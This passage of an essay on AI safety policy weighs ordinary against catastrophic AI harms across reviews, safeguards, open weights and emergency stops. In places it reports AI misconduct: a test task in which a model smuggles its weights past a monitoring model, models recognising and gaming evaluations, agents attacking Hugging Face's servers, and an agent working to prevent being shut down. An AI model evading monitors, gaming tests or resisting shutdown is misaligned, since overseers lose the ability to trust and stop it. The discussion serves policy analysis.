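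They reject a purely engineering definition for a similar reason. It would exclude most proposals for governing AI, as well as theoretical questions such as whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

Some people worry that AI safety would neglect catastrophe if the field also covered ordinary harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it would not prevent more.

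The reply depends on people being able to compare the two kinds of project on their merits. Always choosing the most useful project would prevent the most harm, but funders have to compare a measured fall in discrimination with a guess about extinction, and people in a field that rewards measurable results may underrate the guess. A specialist group could guard against that without claiming the name of the whole field for its own work.

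*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers to find out what safety researchers have studied. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two research databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then read titles and abstracts, and later full texts, and discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

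They sorted the remaining papers by the type of risk each addressed. The table lists the types from most to least common.

| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | An image classifier fails on corrupted or wrongly labelled pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model arrived at its output |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system is for |
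| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot that learns by trial and error breaks something |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody alters the input or the training data to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

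The few papers directly about existential risk are in the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older traditions of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe, and that the common picture of the field as devoted to extinction risk is wrong.

Their method favours that conclusion to some extent. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it copes with bad data, so the search term was bound to bring in papers on noisy labels. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their review left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on catastrophe appears. The count is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research was broad in 2023, but not that the same research helps against both kinds of threat. For example, a method that copes with mislabelled photographs makes a classifier more reliable, but it would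 have done little to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also worry that people who doubt predictions of extinction will resist safety measures presented only as ways to prevent it. Their review did not test this, but if they are right, supporters of a measure have a reason to mention its everyday benefits too.

### Six safeguards compared

Leaving aside emergency stops, which could also act on both kinds of threat, six safeguards show how much the overlap varies.

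Under incident reporting, companies notify an authority or add an entry to a public database when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. This helps directly against ordinary threats, because other companies can fix the same fault before it hurts their customers. It helps against extraordinary threats only if smaller incidents give warning of them, which depends on the argument that small and large failures have the same technical cause.

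Near misses matter most for extraordinary threats. A rule that covered only actual damage might not have required OpenAI to report the agent its staff saw on a message board in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the British government was considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly under a planned cybersecurity law, though it had not settled the details. Reports also have to reach somebody who understands them, and OpenAI's own staff did not understand the significance of what they saw in May.

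Incident records are also used as evidence of how much harm AI does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* combines records that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development collected up to August 2026 with model tests and expert assessments, and concludes that pressure from frontier risks is increasing. The recorded harms affect people's rights, physical safety and property. But reports can increase because more people use AI or because more people report problems, so a count of incidents is weak evidence of the danger per user, and even weaker evidence about a catastrophe that has never occurred.

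Independent testing covers both kinds of threat, though mostly with different tests. The British government's AI Security Institute examines frontier models before and after release. According to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its staff test whether a model helps with crime by asking it many versions of a criminal request, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors. Another model then grades each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. Early versions of the test used only single text requests and checked only whether the model complied.

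To study loss of control, the institute built 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by a monitoring model. A test of whether a model gives embezzlement advice could not replace this one, but the two share laboratory staff, computing equipment and, most importantly, access to unreleased models.

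That access is fragile because the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still judge the institute highly effective, and its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Testing is probably weaker against extraordinary threats, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A fraudster's request looks much the same in a test as in real use, but testers have to stage a fake opportunity to find out whether a model would escape.

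Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model between input and output. It could help with both kinds of threat because a model's behaviour may not reveal enough about either. A bank's model might make decisions that look reasonable while using applicants' postcodes as a stand-in for race, and a deceptive model's answers might look just as reasonable while it waits for an opportunity to do something else. If inspectors could read the internal computation, they might catch both.

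Of the six, interpretability is the most plausible safeguard against both kinds of threat, provided that it works. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that current findings may not apply beyond the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People can accept that limit when they inspect a bank's existing model, but not when they prepare for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how it will be built.

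Legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful, because they can be made to pay for the harm they cause, as when a customer sues over lost data. This fails for extraordinary threats, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing human extinction. If extinction would cost $550 trillion, the figure Apollo's researchers use, the expected harm is $55 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. Liability would give it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability could still help indirectly if the care that companies take to avoid lawsuits over deleted files also makes their agents easier to control.

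A bias audit is even more specialised. An auditor compares how a system treats different groups, for example by checking whether sentencing software wrongly labels black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. If the auditor finds a disparity, they can publish it, and the company or a court can act on it. Stix and Maas suggest that both camps should study whether companies fix products after public criticism, since the answer would apply to unsafe products as well as biased ones. The audit does almost nothing about extraordinary threats, because a model could treat every group equally and still help someone make a pathogen. At most, audits might slow the loss of trust and the growth of inequality described in the argument from accumulation.

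Limits on computing power mainly address extraordinary threats. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so a government could require a licence for any training run above a certain size. That could delay or prevent the models most likely to escape human control. It would do little about fraud or bad advice, which are already possible with existing models, or about harm from sentencing software, which needs hardly any computing power.

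Such limits may also miss some of the progress they are meant to control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce an answer. Larger training runs still help, but a licence that counted only the initial training would cover only the gains from those runs.

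| Safeguard | Effect on ordinary threats | Effect on extraordinary threats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Direct | Through near misses, if small and large failures share causes |
| Independent testing | Direct | Direct but less reliable, and needs separate tests |
| Interpretability | Direct, where it works | Direct, if it works on future models |
| Liability | Direct | Weak, because companies cannot pay |
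| Bias audits | Direct, for one kind of harm | Very weak |
| Limits on computing power | Weak | Direct, but with gaps |

### When a shared measure prevents more harm

A safeguard against both kinds of threat may do less about each than a safeguard designed for only one. Whether it is still the better choice depends on how large the two kinds of harm are.

Suppose ordinary threats cause 1,000 units of harm a year, and expected catastrophic harm (the size of a catastrophe multiplied by its yearly probability) is also 1,000. A government can afford only one of three measures. Measure A cuts ordinary harm by 30 per cent, B cuts expected catastrophic harm by 30 per cent, and C cuts both by 20 per cent.

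| Measure | Harm prevented if expected catastrophic harm is 1,000 | Harm prevented if it is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 |
| B | 300 | 30,000 |
| C | 200 + 200 = 400 | 200 + 20,000 = 20,200 |

If the two harms are equal, the shared measure wins. If expected catastrophic harm is 100,000, the government should choose B, and C comes a clear second. The crossing points follow from the percentages. With E for expected catastrophic harm, C beats A when

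0.2 × (1,000 + E) > 300, so when E is above 500,

and C beats B when

0.2 × (1,000 + E) > 0.3 × E, so when E is below 2,000.

The shared measure is therefore best only if expected catastrophic harm is between half and twice the ordinary harm. That range is very narrow for a quantity nobody can measure. If two people agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but one puts its yearly probability at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 10,000.

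The range widens if the shared measure is closer in strength to the specialised ones. At 25 per cent instead of 20, C is best for anything between 200 and 5,000, and at 30 per cent it is never worse than A or B alone. But if the government could buy both A and B for the price of C, it should, because together they would cut both harms by 30 per cent. To be worth choosing, a shared measure has to be either nearly as strong as the specialised ones or cheaper than buying them separately.

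Stix and Maas's argument is strongest when political support is taken into account, because that can change which measure is better. Suppose expected catastrophic harm is 100,000 units. Only one camp supports B, so it has a 30 per cent chance of becoming law, while both camps support C, which has a 60 per cent chance. B then prevents 9,000 units on average and C prevents 12,120. With these measures, C is the better choice if it is at least about one and a half times as likely to pass as B. People who think catastrophe matters far more than anything else can therefore have good reason to support a weaker measure that others will vote for. The same calculation gives them no reason to support a vague declaration that would pass easily but reduce neither harm.

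### How official bodies have chosen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both ordinary and extraordinary threats from AI. Carina Prunkl, one of its two lead writers, had earlier worked with Jess Whittlestone to clarify the terms "near-term" and "long-term". The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments can use it as shared evidence without agreeing on safeguards.

Its scope is nevertheless narrower than it was a year earlier. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope complements other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. The new edition still covers scams but no longer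 covers bias, though both are ordinary threats.

Britain narrowed its institute's remit at about the same time. The government had founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and on 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse.

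Some experts objected, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, whom The Independent quotes in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. People also disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The technology news site DIGIT reported that bias and free speech had been core parts of its mission until then, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle's assurance is consistent with the announcement only if the institute had done little work on bias before.

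Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in the same department, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. He also wrote that the country must not ignore risks from AI models themselves, as opposed to risks from people who misuse them. Officially, the government was dividing up the work rather than dismissing bias as unimportant.

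The renamed AI Security Institute still studies a wide range of threats, in six research areas: cyber misuse, science that could serve good or harmful ends, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. In spring 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Around the same time, it tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports grants of up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and services such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. These projects could reduce everyday disruption and make a country less likely to collapse after a shock.

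The institute's remit therefore still covers both fraud and loss of control, but leaves bias to others. This separation may be inefficient, because the institute already gets early access to frontier models, and checking those models for bias would probably be easier than negotiating access for a second group of testers.

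## Objections to treating the two together

Some critics of AI safety argue that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money from people whom AI already harms, and that it flatters the companies building the technology. The British government did roughly what they had feared when it told its AI Security Institute to leave bias to other programmes. Some people who put catastrophe first also dislike the grouping, because they think their warning gets lost among lesser complaints. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a measure against catastrophe can make ordinary threats worse.

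### The charge of distraction

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, argues that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It argues that this portrayal also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Although the editorial objects to talk of doomsday, it warns that a race to build AI-powered weapons could lead to a disastrous war.

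In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argue for focusing on the harm AI already does. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software used to cheat workers of wages. They accuse company laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that directs regulators towards imaginary dangers. For example, AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments about the most significant risks. Bender and Hanna call these commitments toothless.

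Part of their case is that language models cannot understand text, let alone reason, so a machine that destroys humanity is a fantasy. This argument has become less convincing since July 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face took complete control of a server, whether or not they understood anything. But the complaint about priorities doesn't depend on what models can do. If a regulator has twenty inspectors and assigns ten to superintelligence, only ten are left to check the software that landlords use to reject tenants.

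In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres question the motives behind the whole project. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of movements ranging from transhumanism to longtermism. According to DAIR's summary of the paper, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that that movement's prejudices survive in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the builders speak of "safety". An idea's origins don't settle whether a danger is real, but they may help explain whose injuries researchers overlook.

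Critics also argue, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can build a system for safety if its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge against a stated load, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose machine to do. This is a good point, but it applies to a wrong prescription as much as to an agent that escapes its test, so if anything it favours treating the two together.

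In a milder version of the objection, critics accept that the catastrophe could happen but argue that it can wait. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms while resources were limited, partly because it saw not "a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Progress since then has made that claim out of date, along with the assurance that there was plenty of time. The commentary also recommended continuing research on the misalignment of current models, because it might provide clues to the larger problem. So even this argument for putting present harms first relies on the two kinds of threat having something in common.

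The claim that distraction has already changed laws is harder to support. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies talk about future harm instead, and notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

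That sequence of events doesn't establish that the warning caused the weakening. Governments also worry about growth and falling behind other countries, and companies lobby in many ways. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, and the group's own position is more moderate. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

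### A low bar for large dangers

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the editors missed a basic rule of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already follow this rule when they admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse.

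For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. Applied to the 8 billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction comes to

8,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 800 expected deaths,

which is a harm that any government would take seriously. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the probability of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent if AI reached human-level intelligence. Even if that were a thousand times too high, it would still be 500 times Price's limit.

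Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger, and that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to meet it. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

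The rule is a persuasive argument against ignoring catastrophe, but Bender and Hanna could accept it and still ask how many inspectors the danger deserves, which Price says less about. The paper recommends considering short-term and long-term risks together to avoid inefficient specialisation, but it doesn't show that joint work would be more efficient. Taken alone, the expected-death calculation could also justify giving nearly all resources to the larger danger, which people who put present harms first fear.

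In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, then doctoral students, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction, which would avoid a choice between the two goals. Whether a particular measure does both depends on the measure, as the comparison of safeguards showed.

### What happens when people read about extinction

If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, those who read them should worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

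Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

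The table gives the average change in each rating after people read about existential risk. The June experiment repeated questions from both earlier ones.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
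| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The rise was less certain on a ten-point version of the same question. Only one result suggests distraction, the May drop of 0.42 in how people rated immediate harm. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests, and it did not recur in June, when participants rated every statement in each category instead of one. Ratings of immediate harm otherwise rose, though only February's rise was clearly more than chance.

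In June, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and immediate harm as more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They expected either to have about the same impact if it happened, which is odd if one of them is the end of humanity. Perhaps they found extinction hard to picture, or used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

These experiments are large and their result is clear, but they tested a narrow question. Five headlines are a brief exposure compared with years of news coverage, and participants could rate one danger highly without rating another lower. A finance ministry can't increase every budget at once, and a parliament has limited time for new laws. Funding could therefore shift from one danger to another even if public concern about both stayed the same. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming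 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same line between individuals and institutions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The British institute's narrower remit and the decision to drop bias from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both fit that pattern. But policymakers have also moved the other way, turning away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025, as Brookings noted with approval. To find out whether work on one kind of harm grows at the other's expense, somebody would need to track the staff and money assigned to each over several years.

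### Do the warnings flatter the companies?

A warning that a product could end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applied the term to OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack. It suggested that the company had turned an embarrassing failure into a demonstration of what its models could do, though not that it had staged the break-in.

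However, the companies do not always profit from their warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* analysis of the words each company had published that year. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics accused the company of having helped to cause the ban. If they are right, Anthropic lost customers because of its warnings. A company can also gain prestige and lose sales from the same warning, so neither effect is much evidence of whether the warning is true. Regulators can avoid having to judge motives by relying on evidence from people who don't sell the product, such as the outside investigators who examined OpenAI's agents.

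### The charge of dilution

In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research group that became MIRI and has long warned about superintelligence, as saying that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans need different names. When one term covers both, a company can publish a fairness audit and claim to take AI safety seriously, and a minister can promise action on AI safety without doing anything about the most dangerous systems.

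Some people who fear extinction helped to broaden the term "AI safety". According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, written by a long-standing member of their community, they adopted the term around 2015 to make concern about extinction respectable, by including goals such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. One of the post's examples is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper about the cleaning robot and the bleach. The post describes the effort as a partial success. Respectability attracted researchers who would never have joined a campaign against extinction, but it also gave them a say in what the term meant.

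In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it was advised to sound more diplomatic and keep to views the public already finds acceptable. It declined, saying it was "simply telling the truth as we know it".

The objection also concerns the measures a broad coalition is likely to choose. Many remedies for ordinary threats, such as liability and incident reporting, start working after something has gone wrong. They help only if there is a second chance, and a superintelligence would not allow one if MIRI's discontinuity objection is right. A government that passed a liability law and set up a reporting scheme might believe it had dealt with AI safety when it had done almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

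This is a serious danger, but separate names would do little about it. Officials can call two problems by different names and still underfund one of them, or keep two budgets and share a testing laboratory. It would be better to ask which threat each measure reduces, and by how much. *What Is AI Safety?* gives similar advice when it recommends judging every project on its merits. Asking this about a liability law, for example, would reveal its limits against extinction, since no company could pay for the damage.

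Warnings about existential risk alone also appear to move few people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. In a message test with 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest.

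Advocates of the stark message could accept these results and still object. Someone alarmed by a message about jobs may want retraining and unemployment pay, and be satisfied when the government provides them, although neither slows the development of a dangerous model. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this either. The two researchers found that people treat existential and immediate risks as distinct, which suggests that readers can keep them apart. But each group read about only one kind of outcome, so nobody saw a warning about extinction alongside one about biased lending.

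### When remedies conflict

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which changes society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. In their view, the largest dangers, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, come from people and companies using AI for their own ends. These dangers may never threaten humanity's existence, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider them extremely serious.

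Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies into two approaches. Nonproliferation limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips or licences for developers. Resilience prepares society for shocks, wherever they come from. Nonproliferation looks attractive against a superintelligence, since governments can watch a handful of laboratories more easily than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor think it does harm when the threat is people misusing AI, because it concentrates power in a few companies and keeps most safety researchers away from the best models. It also leaves many products relying on the same model, so one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Windows.

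The conflict also runs the other way, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading powerful models widely could release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They doubt that compromise will work here, and they reject weighing the two dangers by probability because there is no record of similar events and no precise model of AI risk to base the numbers on. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The true risk from misaligned AI might likewise turn out to be zero. Price had already answered this sort of argument by noting that risk managers constantly work with rough, disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Price's argument is stronger, though a disputed estimate is a poor basis for a costly or permanent restriction.

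Critics who doubt the risk argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would fail long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this argument, because nobody had yet trusted the agents with anything important, but it also partly counts against it, because the agents did their damage during the test.

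Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend avoids the conflict altogether. They sort resilience measures into four groups, and think that three would help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, through transparency rules, research funding and technical expertise in government
- preparing defences, through early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

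Only the fourth group of remedies, which includes open model releases and competition among regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper advises policymakers to pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course. By the paper's own account, then, ordinary and extraordinary threats share many remedies.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject a year later, in response to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson had asked whether AI is a normal technology, and they took him to be endorsing extraordinary government powers to stop companies from selling dangerous systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) gives their reply, which is that such powers would have to keep growing. The nuclear nonproliferation regime could work, at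 great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. To maintain a longer lead, a government might have to license each release or even restrict where researchers travel.

Critics cite encryption as a historical example. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This precedent is more encouraging for software that protects people than for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

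Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to act together, and they think the American government is bad at organising that. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, so a supporter of restrictions can reasonably ask what happens if hospitals are still unprepared when a dangerous model arrives.

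### Open weights

The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computer and modify. Open release reduces both kinds of threat in some ways and increases them in others.

| | How open release can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threats | Small organisations get cheap defensive tools, and outsiders can look for faults | Fraudsters can remove the safeguards |
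| Extraordinary threats | No single company or government controls the technology | An attacker may get help with a pathogen, and nobody can recall the model |

Restricting a dangerous AI ability to stop attackers can also hinder defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the agents attacking it, because the Trump administration had made limits on American models' cybersecurity abilities a condition of their release. Hugging Face turned to Chinese models instead.

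More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) within days. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, so they have financial as well as principled reasons for their position.

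Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published that month. Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category and calls harmless open models a public good. He worries more about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights, and wants to prevent this by denying it advanced chips. But he also thinks open models may carry a higher risk of misuse, because their developers can hardly monitor them and can never withdraw them. He doubts the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years to make and distribute.

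How much a restriction achieves depends on how long defenders need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new closed model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need five months to repair them, and an open model with the same ability appears after three. Hospitals are then exposed for two months:

exposure = time defenders need − head start = 5 − 3 = 2 months

If defenders have a three-month head start and the government helps hospitals make repairs in that time, the exposure disappears. The restriction and the resilience measure work together in this case, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that early testing could give defenders useful time. But if the danger is a virus and a vaccine takes 24 months, the same head start leaves 21 months of exposure. A short delay then helps little, and people have to keep the relevant ability out of open models for years or stop attackers at a later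 step.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to intervene at the later step, when an attacker tries to get the materials, equipment and practical skill an attack still requires. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers ask for. Screening would also protect against attackers who use no AI. However, if Amodei is right that future models could help attackers make do with common materials, screening would catch fewer of them. Laboratories could safely test parts of this factual disagreement before a model's release.

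Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a middle course of making societies more resilient, strengthening safeguards, and setting clear thresholds for open release. One safeguard is to try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing its weights, but critics have found that this can weaken useful abilities or that users can get around it.

This kind of conflict is a reason not to apply one remedy to both threats, but also a reason for somebody to consider them together. If one agency were responsible only for catastrophe and another only for competition, neither would have reason to weigh the danger of the virus against the harm to the company that cannot defend itself. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks they would have to be global to be effective. The hard decision is what to do when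 an open model fails. If the government can't block the release, the test may change little, but if it can, it has the licensing power that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

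## Emergency stops: what it takes to stop an AI system

An emergency stop is any mechanism for rapidly slowing, suspending or shutting down an AI system. Bills and newspapers usually call it a "kill switch", though many designs would leave the system intact. People who group ordinary and extraordinary threats like the idea because it doesn't require knowing why a system is misbehaving. When Summer Yue ran to her computer to end her email agent, it didn't matter whether the agent was misaligned or had only lost an instruction. A business owner who fears for their files and a researcher who fears superintelligence can therefore ask for the same switch, even if they disagree about which threat to worry about.

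People still have to know that something is wrong, find the right machine and be willing to switch it off. Factory and railway workers have long experience of how hard that can be.

### What industrial stops take for granted

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A factory may have one big switch that turns off every machine. A Berkeley researcher quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* calls such a switch for AI "more of an aspiration than a reality".

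Even a simple emergency stop can fail. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a February 2026 accident at a station in Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and the man died ten days later. Stopping an escalator suddenly without good reason can also injure riders.

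Other machines are harder to stop safely. Operators who shut down a chemical plant too abruptly can cause the leak they wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to follow a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others on the line. Perez adds that only AI presents a further difficulty, because a capable agent might work out how people plan to stop it and act to prevent them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, identify three assumptions behind the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI system:

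- They notice the dangerous activity in time.
- They can trace it to machines within their reach.
- Interrupting it won't create an even greater hazard.

The escalator met all three conditions but still stopped too late because nobody pressed the button. AI systems often fail to meet at least one of them, and which one varies by system.

| | Chatbot on its developer's servers | Agent working across several services | System running a power grid |
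|---|---|---|---|
| Will people notice in time? | Often not, if each conversation does only a little harm | Perhaps, though each service sees only part of the activity | Usually, if the fault is sudden |
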